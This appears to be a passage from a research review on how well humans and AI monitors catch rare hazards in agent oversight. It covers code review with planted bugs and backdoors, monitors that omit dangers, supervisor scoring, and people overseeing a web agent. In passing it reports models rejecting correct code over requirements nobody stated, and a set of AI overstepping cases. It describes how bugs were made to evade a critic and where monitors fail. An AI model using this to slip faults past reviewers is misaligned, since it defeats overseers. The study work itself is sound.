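It is less clear how far the vigilance decrement applies to reviewing an agent. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that vigilance experiments use brief signals, whereas radiologists and baggage screeners keep each image in view until they choose to move on. A permission prompt is similar to those images because it stays on screen until the reviewer answers. A live log of an agent's actions is closer to the vigilance experiments, because a dangerous line can scroll past while the reviewer is looking elsewhere.

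This difference may also change the prevalence effect. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* studied a search in which people waited for targets to appear, with no separate trials. The rate of targets did not affect false alarms, possibly because people did not have to give a yes-or-no answer about each picture and so had less occasion to guess from how common targets were. Results from approve-or-refuse tests may therefore not apply to live monitoring.

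In the galaxy experiment, accuracy stayed level over the 150 pictures, but that is a short session compared with a working day. In a longer test, if a reviewer sees 200 commands an hour and one in 1,000 is dangerous, an eight-hour day contains 1.6 hazards on average, far too few to compare the morning with the afternoon. Planting 30 hazards in the first hour and 30 in the last would allow a rough comparison, but 15% of the commands in those hours would then be dangerous, so hazards would no longer be rare. Giving each reviewer a single hazard at a random time, as with drivers, would avoid this problem but require many more people.

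### False threats in real baggage

Airport security plants hazards in real work through threat image projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener reports the threat and then reveals that it was artificial. This gives screeners practice and lets their employer measure how often they miss the inserted threats.

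Real threats would provide too few cases. Caruso and colleagues cite an official count of 5,028 firearms stopped at American checkpoints in the first nine months of 2024. That is about 18 a day for the whole country. By contrast, if a screener examined 1,000 bags in a shift and the software planted a threat in one in 100, the screener would meet ten a shift and 300 in 30 shifts. (The planting rate is invented.)

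The measured miss rate would apply to a screener who sees a threat in one bag in 100, and it might rise if the software stopped planting threats. But the software can keep planting them indefinitely, so threats are as frequent on the job as in the test. This solves much of the problem with enriched tests, provided that real threats look like the planted ones.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that people missed fewer targets when known targets, with feedback, were scattered through the task. When people searched for two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared among the known targets. A company that regularly planted file deletions among its agents' commands might therefore train its reviewers to catch deletions but do little to help them detect data leaks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting targets did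 not improve sensitivity over having two people check each image, so planting is not always the best use of effort.

### Crowds that make the same mistake

Whether adding reviewers reduces misses depends on how the reviewers err and how their answers are combined. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied this with pictures of white blood cells, some of them cancerous cells called blasts.

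Researchers first reanalysed experiments with 96 students. One group of 39 sorted pictures in blocks containing 25%, 50% or 75% blasts. The other 57 saw balanced blocks and then blocks with either 10% or 90% blasts. The students were told the share of blasts before each block and got no feedback in the main part. As blasts became rarer, the students missed more of them and raised fewer false alarms. When 10% of the pictures were blasts, students missed 51.1% of the blasts on average.

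Epping and colleagues then took the majority vote of seven randomly chosen answers to each picture. This reduced errors in nearly every condition, but at 10% blasts it increased misses, and at 90% it increased false alarms. If each reviewer catches a hazard with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three catches it with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If reviewers err independently and each misses a share p of hazards, a majority vote misses less than p when p is between 0 and 50%, and more than p when p is between 50% and 100%. With seven reviewers who each miss 30%, the vote misses about 13%. If each misses 51.1%, the vote misses about 52%, and adding more reviewers makes the result worse.

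Another rule is to stop an action if any reviewer objects. Seven independent reviewers who each miss 51.1% of hazards would together miss only 0.9%. But this rule also produces more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of harmless actions, the group stops about 30% of them.

Both calculations assume that reviewers' errors are independent. *Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, so a second look has a good chance of finding them. When people missed a hard-to-see target, they were more likely to miss it again. If a command is dangerous for a reason that none of the seven reviewers understands, all seven will approve it, whichever voting rule applies.

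### Correcting the crowd

Epping and colleagues next ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. (Two of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, which runs the platform.) Blasts made up 20% of the pictures that needed labels. These were mixed with pictures that had known answers, which made up a third of the total and gave users feedback, much as projected threats do. Blasts made up either 20% or 50% of the pictures with known answers. Some users answered yes or no, and others gave a probability.

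When half of the feedback pictures were blasts, users missed fewer blasts in the unlabelled stream but raised more false alarms. The stream itself had not changed, so seeing frequent blasts in the feedback had affected how users judged the rare ones.

The researchers also corrected the probabilities after the users had given them. They used this formula, where p is the stated probability and f is the corrected one:

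ln[f / (1 − f)] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

They estimated α and β from the pictures with known answers, first for each user and then for the averaged answers of nine users. The approximate results with 20% blasts in the feedback were:

| Source of the label | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One user, uncorrected | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| Nine users, yes-or-no answers | 28% | under 3% |
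| One user, corrected probability | 58% | 3% |
| Nine users, average of corrected probabilities | 55% | under 3% |
| Nine users, average corrected again | 9% | 3% |

Correcting each user's ratings separately increased misses, because a person who can't distinguish the cells well should rarely be more than 50% sure of a blast when only 20% are blasts. Nine people who each lean slightly towards "blast" together provide more evidence than any one of them does, but a plain average ignores this. In one example, about 75% of the pictures with an average rating between 29% and 43% were blasts. The second correction raised such ratings above 50%.

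This correction is an impressive improvement that takes little effort. It requires probability estimates from reviewers and a supply of cases with known answers, and a 20% hazard rate is still far higher than the likely rate of dangerous commands. The correction also depends on the known cases having roughly the same mix as the real ones.

Image classifiers trained on these labels mostly reproduced their errors. Those trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, compared with 28% for the labels. A program that learns oversight from human decisions may therefore learn people's tendency to miss rare hazards, just as the Atari Blocker apparently learned its labellers' mistakes.

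### Program overseers

The rarity of hazards can't affect a program that judges each command separately. It could affect a language model that reads a long session before judging the latest command, because its input may include a thousand harmless actions.

Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, had three small open models use a tool repeatedly and varied how often it failed, from 20% of calls to 0.01%. When Mao demanded an explanation immediately after each failure, the average answer was longest, at 28 words, when 5% of calls failed, and was 17 to 19 words at the three lowest rates. The models' stated confidence was about 53% at the highest failure rate and between 73% and 90% at the three lowest.

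These averages suggest that rarity matters, but a regression on 210 individual failures found no statistically significant curve in either measure. The experiment also measured how much the models wrote and how confident they claimed to be, but not how many hazards they would have stopped.

In Mao's first run, each test at the three lowest failure rates had only 50 calls, and none of these 90 tests contained a failure. On a graph, the missing data looked like a collapse in the models' responses, and Mao nearly reported it as one. Mao then put one failure in each test, after an artificial history of successes. This made it possible to test the lowest rates, but the tests were less realistic.

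In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave four models 64 written radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and a life-threatening problem, such as a collapsed lung. When asked for all significant findings, the models reported the life-threatening problem almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o reported that problem in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

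On a smaller set of 24 cases, GPT-5 never reported the second problem in its valid answers to the narrower request, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely did. Claude Opus 4.8 usually reported it, even when told to mention nothing else. Model size and the lack of a reasoning step therefore don't fully explain the omissions, although newer models may behave differently.

One could object that a model asked about a nodule is only following instructions. Shin replies that instructions also cause the human version of this error, as when people counting basketball passes overlook a person in a gorilla suit. Those people generally don't notice the gorilla, but when a model doesn't mention a danger, we can't tell whether it failed to register the danger or left it out as irrelevant. The practical risk for oversight is the same in both cases, because a monitor told to look for data leaks may not mention that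 the agent is about to delete a database.

A second model can help catch omissions. Shin gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the case description and GPT-4o mini's narrow report and asked it to flag critical omissions. Claude found the missing problem in all 24 cases that had one and raised a false alert in three of 24 cases that didn't. But every case in the main experiment contained a hazard, so the results concern the wording of the task and don't measure the effect of rarity.

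If a language model missed more hazards after a long harmless session, the result would resemble the prevalence effect but might not have the same cause. The model might be continuing a pattern of approvals in its input, or making poor use of instructions given thousands of lines earlier. Neither Mao nor Shin claims that a model works like a human observer. The distinction matters for remedies because rest can help a person but not a model, which might instead benefit from a fresh session.

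An experimenter could test for such an effect by presenting the same dangerous commands after ten harmless actions and after 10,000, with matching harmless commands in both positions. Comparing d′ and c between the two positions would show whether the long history had made the model less able to recognise danger (lower d′) or less willing to report it (higher c).

### A reviewer who sees one hazard a month

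The best evidence that tests can mislead when they make hazards more common than in practice comes from breast screening. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe compared readings of the same cancers in clinical practice and in a test where cancer was common. Participants missed 30% of the cancers in practice and 12% in the test, although the cancers were equally visible in both. The test result would have understated the real miss rate by a factor of 2.5.

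Suppose a reviewer checks 4,000 commands a month, 200 on each of 20 working days, and one of them is dangerous. In an enriched test, this reviewer misses 16% of hazards. If sensitivity stays the same and the threshold moves as far as it seems to have moved in the mammography study, the miss rate at work would be about 36%. With the larger shift implied by the 2005 tool-search experiment, it would be about 48%. Both estimates may be too low, because one in 4,000 is much rarer than the 1% in that experiment.

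As with drivers, reweighting can't correct for this change in behaviour. An enriched test can still measure whether a person can recognise a hazard at all. If reviewers miss a hazard when one command in five is dangerous, they will probably miss it at work too. The test can also compare two ways of displaying commands, as long as the better display's advantage doesn't depend on reviewers expecting hazards.

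To measure the miss rate at work, the employer would have to plant hazards at close to their natural frequency. Planting one a month would double the number this reviewer sees and still leave them very rare. After a year, the reviewer would have faced 12 planted hazards, and if the reviewer missed three, the estimated miss rate of 25% would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Planting one a month for each of 300 reviewers would reduce the standard error to about 2.5 points in the first month, but the estimate would be a group average, with almost no information about any one reviewer.

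## Programming tasks with planted faults and backdoors

Code suits research on rare hazards because anyone can run it and check the result. For a function that calculates what each gym member owes, a test can supply some charges and compare the function's answer with the correct total. Researchers then don't have to rely on a labeller's opinion, as they often do with dangerous commands. They can also hide some tests from the reviewer. A program with a silent defect passes every test the reviewer can see but fails a hidden one.

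However, the known answer is only as reliable as the tests behind it. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), language models reviewed digital circuit designs, and simulations determined which designs were correct. Most of the models at first seemed to miss 30–50% of one group of bugs, but an audit revealed errors in the simulations that had distorted the results.

### Mistakes, planted bugs and backdoors

An honest mistake is a fault that a programmer or a model makes while trying to write correct code. A planted bug is a fault that an experimenter inserts on purpose. A backdoor is code designed to misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears, such as a particular input. An experimenter can plant a backdoor too, so the last two categories overlap.

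Most mistakes have some chance of showing up in ordinary use, so enough ordinary tests will eventually expose them. Such tests may never expose a backdoor, because its trigger may never occur by chance, but whoever chose the trigger can still supply it. A testbed introduced in 2023 mixes sound and backdoored answers to programming-competition problems, and researchers use it to score how well an overseer tells them apart. Most of the evidence on code review, though, comes from mistakes and planted bugs.

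### Two frequencies

The hazard frequency in code depends on both the share of programs that contain a fault and the share of inputs that trigger it. In one task that Dissanayake and colleagues gave their participants, a function should add up each member's charges and subtract refunds. The faulty version ignores refunds, so its total is still right for members who have never had one.

In an example with invented numbers, two agents each write 1,000 billing programs. The first agent sometimes forgets to handle refunds, which 1 account in 200 has. The second forgets only refunds in a foreign currency, which 1 account in 2,000 has, but it makes this mistake in ten times as many programs.

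| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with the fault | 20 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Accounts that set it off | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Wrong bills before testing | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Faulty programs that pass a test on 100 random accounts | 12 | 190 |
| Wrong bills from the programs that pass | 0.6 in 10,000 | 0.96 in 10,000 |

Before testing, the two agents do equal harm, because the product of the two frequencies is the same. An overseer who reads the first agent's programs finds a fault in only one of 50, so the prevalence effect is a serious worry. The second agent's programs contain a fault in one of five cases, but random tests hardly help to expose it. For a 95% chance of exposing the fault in a given program, a tester needs about 600 random accounts for the first agent and 6,000 for the second, but only one account if the tester thinks of trying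 the right kind of refund.

The second frequency also depends on who uses the program. In another task, a function merges overlapping classes in a timetable, and the faulty version also merges back-to-back classes. A gym that runs classes back to back would get wrong results every day, but one that leaves ten minutes between classes would never notice the fault.

### Silent defects in the laboratory

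Dissanayake and colleagues analysed results from 36 people aged 19 to 35 who knew at least basic Python. Each person did two rounds of three tasks, and in each task a coding agent wrote one short function. In each round, one function was correct, one had a silent defect, and one had an obvious defect that made the supplied checks fail. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The function had to pass the checks before they could hand it in, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

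Of the 71 silent defects with usable results, participants found and fixed 28 and missed 43 (61%). In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was nearly as high after a miss as after a catch, so a manager would have learned very little by asking participants whether they were sure.

Time was a better indicator of whether participants had fixed the defect. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of that difference must be the time the repair took. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing in the successful tasks (62%, against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish the successful tasks from the others.

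Few of the failures came from doing nothing. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond what the study required. The trouble was with what they checked:

- In 23 cases the checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to look over its own code.
- In 40 cases participants examined a risk specific to the task, and 35 of these checks produced evidence that exposed the defect.
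- In five of those 35 cases they did not realise what the evidence meant, and in another four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

That leaves 26 successes, and participants fixed two more defects in other ways. A useful check for the billing function was to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the balance came to zero. Rerunning the supplied example could not expose the fault.

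Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The fix rate varied more by defect than by skill level. Participants fixed 9 of 12 billing faults but only 1 of 12 timetable faults, so a different set of six tasks could easily have produced a much higher or lower overall rate.

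### What a visible failure does to the next review

Participants fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the second round, up from 10 of 36 in the first, after the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they aimed the checks better and understood the results more often. One participant, who had felt good about all three solutions but failed a task, began to suspect a trap after seeing the feedback.

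Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. A visible failure may make people suspicious, and a single success may be enough to reassure them.

This would be important if true, but the evidence is thin. The 11 tasks came from only six people. If the tasks are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for 1 in 11 runs from nearly zero to 41%, and one more catch would have made the difference statistically insignificant on a simple test of the counts. The difference did hold up when Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty, and they call the result suggestive. Across the whole study, people fixed about the same share of silent defects before an obvious failure in the round (39%) as after one (40%).

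Hazards were also very common. A third of the tasks had a silent defect and another third an obvious one, so an alert participant would soon have learned to distrust the agent. A reviewer whose agent is nearly always right has less reason to look for the untested refund, and the prevalence effect suggests that such a reviewer would miss more than 61%. But some participants said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check serious work more carefully. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

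A more realistic frequency of silent defects would require much more of each participant's time. The silent-defect tasks took nearly eight minutes each on average. If other tasks took as long and only one in 50 had a silent defect, each participant would have to work for more than six hours to provide one observation.

### OpenAI's critics and the bugs that people inserted

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI tested as a code reviewer. OpenAI trained its models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so buggy code could earn a good rating if the raters overlooked the bug. CriticGPT was meant to help raters find such bugs by writing comments on the code.

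To know in advance what a critique should find, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors described each bug as though they had found it in a review. They also had access to a critic model, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code and rated each one on several criteria, including whether it mentioned the inserted bug, and the researchers used those ratings to train CriticGPT.

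Unaltered answers would have made poor training data, because many contain no serious bug and raters may be unable to tell whether a critique's more obscure complaints are right. When a bug has been inserted, the rater knows at least one thing the critique should mention. Raters agreed more often on whether a critique had mentioned the inserted bug than on its other qualities. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

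CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the same pool of contractors, reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and partly because they sometimes didn't know the software library involved.

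The models also invented problems and raised trivial ones far more often than people did. A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs but also raises more false alarms, so the researchers added a search procedure to control the length of the critiques. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

CriticGPT also found faults in answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem and a person reviewed the answer with its critique, the person substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. A second rater without a critique did so for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison probably overstates CriticGPT's benefit, because the 24% appears to cover only answers it had already flagged.

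An early version of the critic gave no significant help on difficult competition problems. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to choose between them without running the code. The critic may have struggled because it had one attempt at finding the flaw, whereas OpenAI had sampled many answers to get a correct solution to each problem.

### Planted bugs compared with natural ones

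McAleese and colleagues also tested the critics on natural bugs, meaning errors that ChatGPT had made and a rater had noticed. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch. But the natural collection, like Anthropic's 52 real cases of overstepping, leaves out whatever everybody missed, so it makes natural bugs look easier to catch than they are.

*RTLReviewBench* avoids this problem by using simulations to find the natural bugs, and it reports the opposite result. Twelve models reviewed two versions of each of 42 circuit designs, one with a natural bug written by a language model and one with a planted bug. They missed the natural bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the planted bug in 9 of 504 (1.8%). The planted bugs were single changes, such as a swapped operator, which may stand out more than a bug in code that a model generated to look right.

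These results are compatible because OpenAI's contractors tried to get their bugs past a critic, while the circuit bugs came from a simple mechanical edit. Whether planted bugs are harder or easier than natural ones depends on who plants them, how hard they try, and how researchers collect the natural ones.

A much larger experiment shows how easily a comparison between inserted and natural bugs can mislead. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 students on an introductory programming course who prompted a model to write code. If the code failed the hidden tests, the student saw it unchanged. If it passed, the model was then prompted to insert a bug before the student saw it. Students solved the problem in their next step 90% of the time when the first response contained an inserted bug, compared with 51% when it contained a natural one. The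 median repair by hand changed 4 characters for inserted bugs and 24 for natural ones.

The figures don't establish that the inserted bugs were easier. Pădurean and colleagues warn against reading them as a causal comparison, because students encountered an inserted bug only after writing a prompt good enough to produce correct code. The students also saw which tests had failed, so none of these bugs was silent.

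Planted bugs can be hard to tell from real ones. For *SWE-Synth* (2025), eleven people experienced in Python classified bugs as artificial or real and were right 55% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. This is reassuring because a reviewer who can tell that a bug was planted could flag it without understanding it. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), which inserts security flaws into existing code, warns that a sudden change of style might give them away. But a planted bug that looks natural can still be much easier to find than the natural bugs that cause trouble in practice.

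*Beyond Single Bugs* also acknowledges that its benchmark can overcount false alarms. The benchmark treats the original code as free of flaws, so if a model finds a genuine existing flaw, that counts as an error. The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, handled this better. Experts planted vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software, but competitors could also score by finding and repairing previously unknown ones, as *PatchIsland* (2026) explains. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), one system found 77% of the planted vulnerabilities and some unintentional ones. The percentage of unintentional vulnerabilities it found can't be calculated because nobody knows how many there were.

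Some faults are visible only to a reviewer who knows the field. In small experiments for *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude caught all five ordinary planted bugs in every run. Other bugs broke a convention that the code didn't mention. For example, one function flagged an aircraft for maintenance only when both its flying hours and its number of flights had reached their limits, though either should have been enough. Detection rates for these bugs ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. Another function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known points, and in all five reviews Claude criticized something else and declared the function correct.

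### AI code review in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly use natural bugs from the history of real projects. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 changes to open-source software, each of which introduced a bug that people later confirmed. They gave review agents the state of the project at the time, without mentioning that there was a bug. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, identified the bug among its five most serious comments in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older, did so in 47.7%.

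Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the change went into the software, and the rest were found only afterwards. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the first group and 64.2% of the second, so the bugs that people missed were also harder for the model. This is a problem for anyone relying on a model to catch what people overlook. The second group also leaves out any bugs that nobody has found.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. They average 100% for the bugs people had caught and 64.2% for the others, which assumes that people would still catch everything they caught before. That assumption may not hold. The same paper cites a controlled study in which AI reviews drew expert developers' attention to minor issues and did not help them find more severe ones.

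Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes to a large company's private code. In the open-source changes, 46% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 23% in the private code. Finding the others required knowledge of the wider project or a test run. Agents rarely ran the code, and Opus 5 did so in fewer than one in ten of its turns.

Detection rates are much lower on other benchmarks. The strongest systems in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) detected about a third of 584 known defects. In *PROBE* (2026), agents searched whole projects rather than reviewing a particular change, and none found more than 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. These rates depend on the models, tasks and scoring, so there is no single current miss rate for AI code review.

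*PROBE* also reports that a panel of language models judged most of the agents' other findings to be real bugs. The agents tended to find local faults, such as wrong arithmetic, while maintainers more often fixed incomplete handling of inputs. A benchmark that counts everything outside its list as a false alarm will therefore make such agents look less precise than they are. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by not scoring the other comments. But each of their tasks contains a bug, so the benchmark can't show how an agent behaves when there is none.

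Rejecting correct code matters a great deal when faults are rare. In *RTLReviewBench*, the models rejected 21–22% of the correct designs. If 2% of designs were faulty, and the models missed 5.6% of those and rejected 22% of the others, only about 8% of their rejections would concern a real bug. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) classifies the reasons models give for rejecting correct code. Models sometimes cite requirements or extreme cases that the task never mentioned, or object to slow code when the task didn't require speed.

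OpenAI built its later code reviewer with this in mind. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues explain that they accepted a somewhat higher miss rate in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. A comment is worth making if this is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

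In an invented example, checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten minutes. If the bug would waste an hour, the reviewer should comment when the chance that the bug is real is at least 21%. If the bug would waste 100 hours, a 0.25% chance is enough. A reviewer that used the same threshold for every bug would suppress many warnings about the rare, severe faults that matter most for safety. Developers can adjust OpenAI's reviewer with written instructions, but this helps only if they know which faults to look for.

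OpenAI reports that developers edit their code in response to about 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written changes and 46% of those on changes written entirely by Codex, its coding agent. Some of those edits may have been unnecessary. In a separate test, the reviewer found a larger share of the known issues in human-written code than of those in Codex's code. The reviewer and Codex are the same underlying model and may share blind spots, but the test doesn't show that this caused the gap. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

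## Computer agents about to take an irreversible action

Testbeds for agents that do office or web work often consult the overseer earlier than coding testbeds do, because a faulty function can be repaired before anyone uses it, but an email can't be recalled once a customer has read it. The agent works in a simulation, where it can search and read freely. The simulation pauses before each action that the agent can't undo, and the overseer decides whether it should go ahead.

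Consulting the overseer only before irreversible actions takes up much less of their attention than consulting them at every step. In Canale and Soulis's simulated shop, a run pauses for the overseer 17 times on average, while the failed runs average 66 steps. But the agent may make its mistake long before a pause, for example by skipping a memo, and the overseer then has to notice that something is missing.

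### The tasks in the simulated shop

The agents have 15 basic tools, ten of which only look things up. The other five count as irreversible: issuing a refund, cancelling an order, sending an email, adjusting stock and declaring the task complete.

In one kind of task, a customer is owed compensation for late deliveries. The agent has to find the current policy, subtract earlier refunds, apply an annual cap and ignore a false claim in the customer's message. In another, the agent handles a product recall and must find every affected order, including those that contain the product under an old code or as part of a bundle. The hardest versions put some facts in images, such as a handwritten delivery date. These versions accounted for 33 of the 62 failures in the test, and in 17 of those the agent never opened an image.

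Canale and Soulis considered a failed run only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task. They then restarted the run five times from its first irreversible action and kept it if at most one restart succeeded. This selection makes the scores more stable, but it excludes most of the slips that an agent makes once in a hundred attempts, which are the hazards that are hardest to study in any other way.

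The agents were small models. The researchers also tried to collect failures from a stronger model, but 210 attempts at 70 tasks produced only three repeated failures, none of which passed the restart check.

### One intervention, scored by replay

The supervisor can replace only one action per run and doesn't know whether the run will fail. It can't advise the agent, because the simulation removes explanations from the replacement action and shortens other text. It can help only by changing something in the shop or making the agent look something up.

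If the supervisor intervenes, its score is the gain in success rate over the agent's original action, minus 5 points for interrupting. If it never intervenes, it scores zero. Breaking a run that would have succeeded carries no separate penalty, because the comparison with the original action already penalises it. For example, if the agent succeeds in all five continuations with its original refund but in only two of five after the supervisor changes the amount, the supervisor scores 40 − 100 − 5 = −65. If all five continuations still succeed after the change, it loses only the 5 points for interrupting.

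The comparison makes a large difference. When Canale and Soulis restarted the failed runs at a random step and repeated the agent's own action there, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

### Why not score against labels?

Many earlier tests measure whether an overseer picks the step that an annotator labelled as the decisive mistake. But a run can have several good points to intervene. If an agent skips reading the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, an overseer could make it read the policy or correct the amount. Either might work, but a test with only one labelled step would count one of them as wrong.

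Annotators can also disagree about where a failure began. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a language model read 88 failed runs that people had labelled. In 37 of them, it placed the original error before the step people had called decisive. The earliest error and the decisive one can differ, so the people may not have been wrong. But an overseer's score would depend on which one annotators were asked to find.

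Guessing can also score well against labels. Canale and Soulis cite a study in which always naming the last step was right 67–96% of the time on existing test sets. But when they made GPT-6.1 Sol act at the last step of every failed run, its replay score fell by 17 points.

Another comparison scored 13 models that explained failed runs afterwards, both on how often they agreed with a label and on how well they repaired the runs. The label was the step that most of the other models chose. GPT-6 Astra agreed with it most often (87% of runs) but ranked eighth at repair. The repair ranks are uncertain because none of the differences between models was statistically reliable.

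One run shows how much a small difference can matter. The agent had failed to send a customer a complete email about compensation. Nine models each rewrote the email at step 43, and four or five of the five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five for the original. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42, and all five continuations failed, whereas three of five succeeded with the agent's own refund. An annotator might still have called step 42 a near miss.

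Replay directly measures how much an overseer benefits the task, which is what an employer would want to know. Its main drawback is that researchers must be able to restore the environment exactly, which they can do with a simulated shop but not with a real bank or a customer's inbox. It also counts only what a single action can repair, and five of the 62 failures went unrepaired in every model's continuations.

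### Noticing trouble without fixing it

Five models supervised the 62 failing runs and 25 successful ones live:

| Supervisor | Intervened in failing runs | Gain in success rate on failing runs (points) | Intervened in successful runs | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 45.5 | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 43.5 | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
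| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 32.9 | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 30.6 | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

Counted by run, the supervisors' miss rate was never above 5%. They nearly always stepped in, but often at the wrong moment or with the wrong correction. Their interventions raised the success rate by only 31 to 46 points, so many runs still failed. A test that recorded only whether they objected would have found almost no difference between the supervisors on the failing runs.

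GPT-6.1 Sol may have done worst because of how and when it intervened. On failing runs, 81% of its interventions made the agent read something, compared with 41–48% for the other supervisors, and its interventions came about a third of the way through on average. The agent still had to make the later decision by itself and could repeat its mistake.

Interventions in successful runs did no measurable harm. The supervisor usually sent its own refund or email in place of the agent's, and the agent still finished the task. This is encouraging, but there were only 17 such interventions across all five supervisors.

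Supervisors could have guessed the outcome by recognising an agent's style, because 18 of the 25 successful runs came from one strong agent and all the failures came from weaker ones. Canale and Soulis added six successful runs by weaker agents to check this. Supervisors wrongly intervened in 8% of the weaker agents' successful runs and 18% of the strong agent's, whereas relying on style would have produced more wrong interventions for the weaker agents.

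The net scores depend heavily on how common failures are, and 71% of these runs were heading for failure. On average, Gemini 3.8 Flash gains about 41 points per failing run after deducting points for its interruptions, and loses 0.4 points per successful run (two interruptions in 25 runs, at 5 points each). It would lose more points than it gained if fewer than about one run in 100 were heading for failure. For GPT-6 Luna, which made eight needless interruptions in 25 successful runs, that threshold would be about one in 18.

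However, this assumes that an interruption is as bad as a 5-point rise in the chance of failure. That may be reasonable if the failure is a wrong refund, but if it would destroy a company's database, a 5-point rise is far worse than an interruption.

### People watching a web agent

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied human overseers. The researchers built 16 mock shopping, social media and video sites, each with one dark pattern. Dark patterns are page designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box to share personal data.

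Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's web agent, Operator, on the other eight. They watched recordings of Operator and could pause them. Letting a recording continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as an objection. Nobody told them that the study was about dark patterns.

Across the 16 designs, participants avoided the manipulation an average of 72% of the time alone and 85% when overseeing. Tang and colleagues write that, when overseeing, people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows improvement in 10, no change in 4 and a decline in 2.

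The agent may deserve much of the credit. When the researchers had tested Operator alone, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user in the other five tasks. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, participants needed only to let Operator continue in those 11 tasks. The other five are a better test of the overseer:

| Design | Avoided alone | Avoided when overseeing |
|---|---|---|
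| Harmful default settings | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded questions | 46% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Disguised information | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

Even on the five tasks where the agent alone had stopped to ask, overseers avoided the hazard only 54% of the time on average. Each task's percentage comes from only about 11 people, so one person's decision changes it by about nine points.

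Participants noticed manipulation less often when overseeing the agent than when working alone, reporting none in 66% of overseen tasks and 59% of those they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen. The agent's plan appeared in one panel and its actions in another, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions while doing so. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

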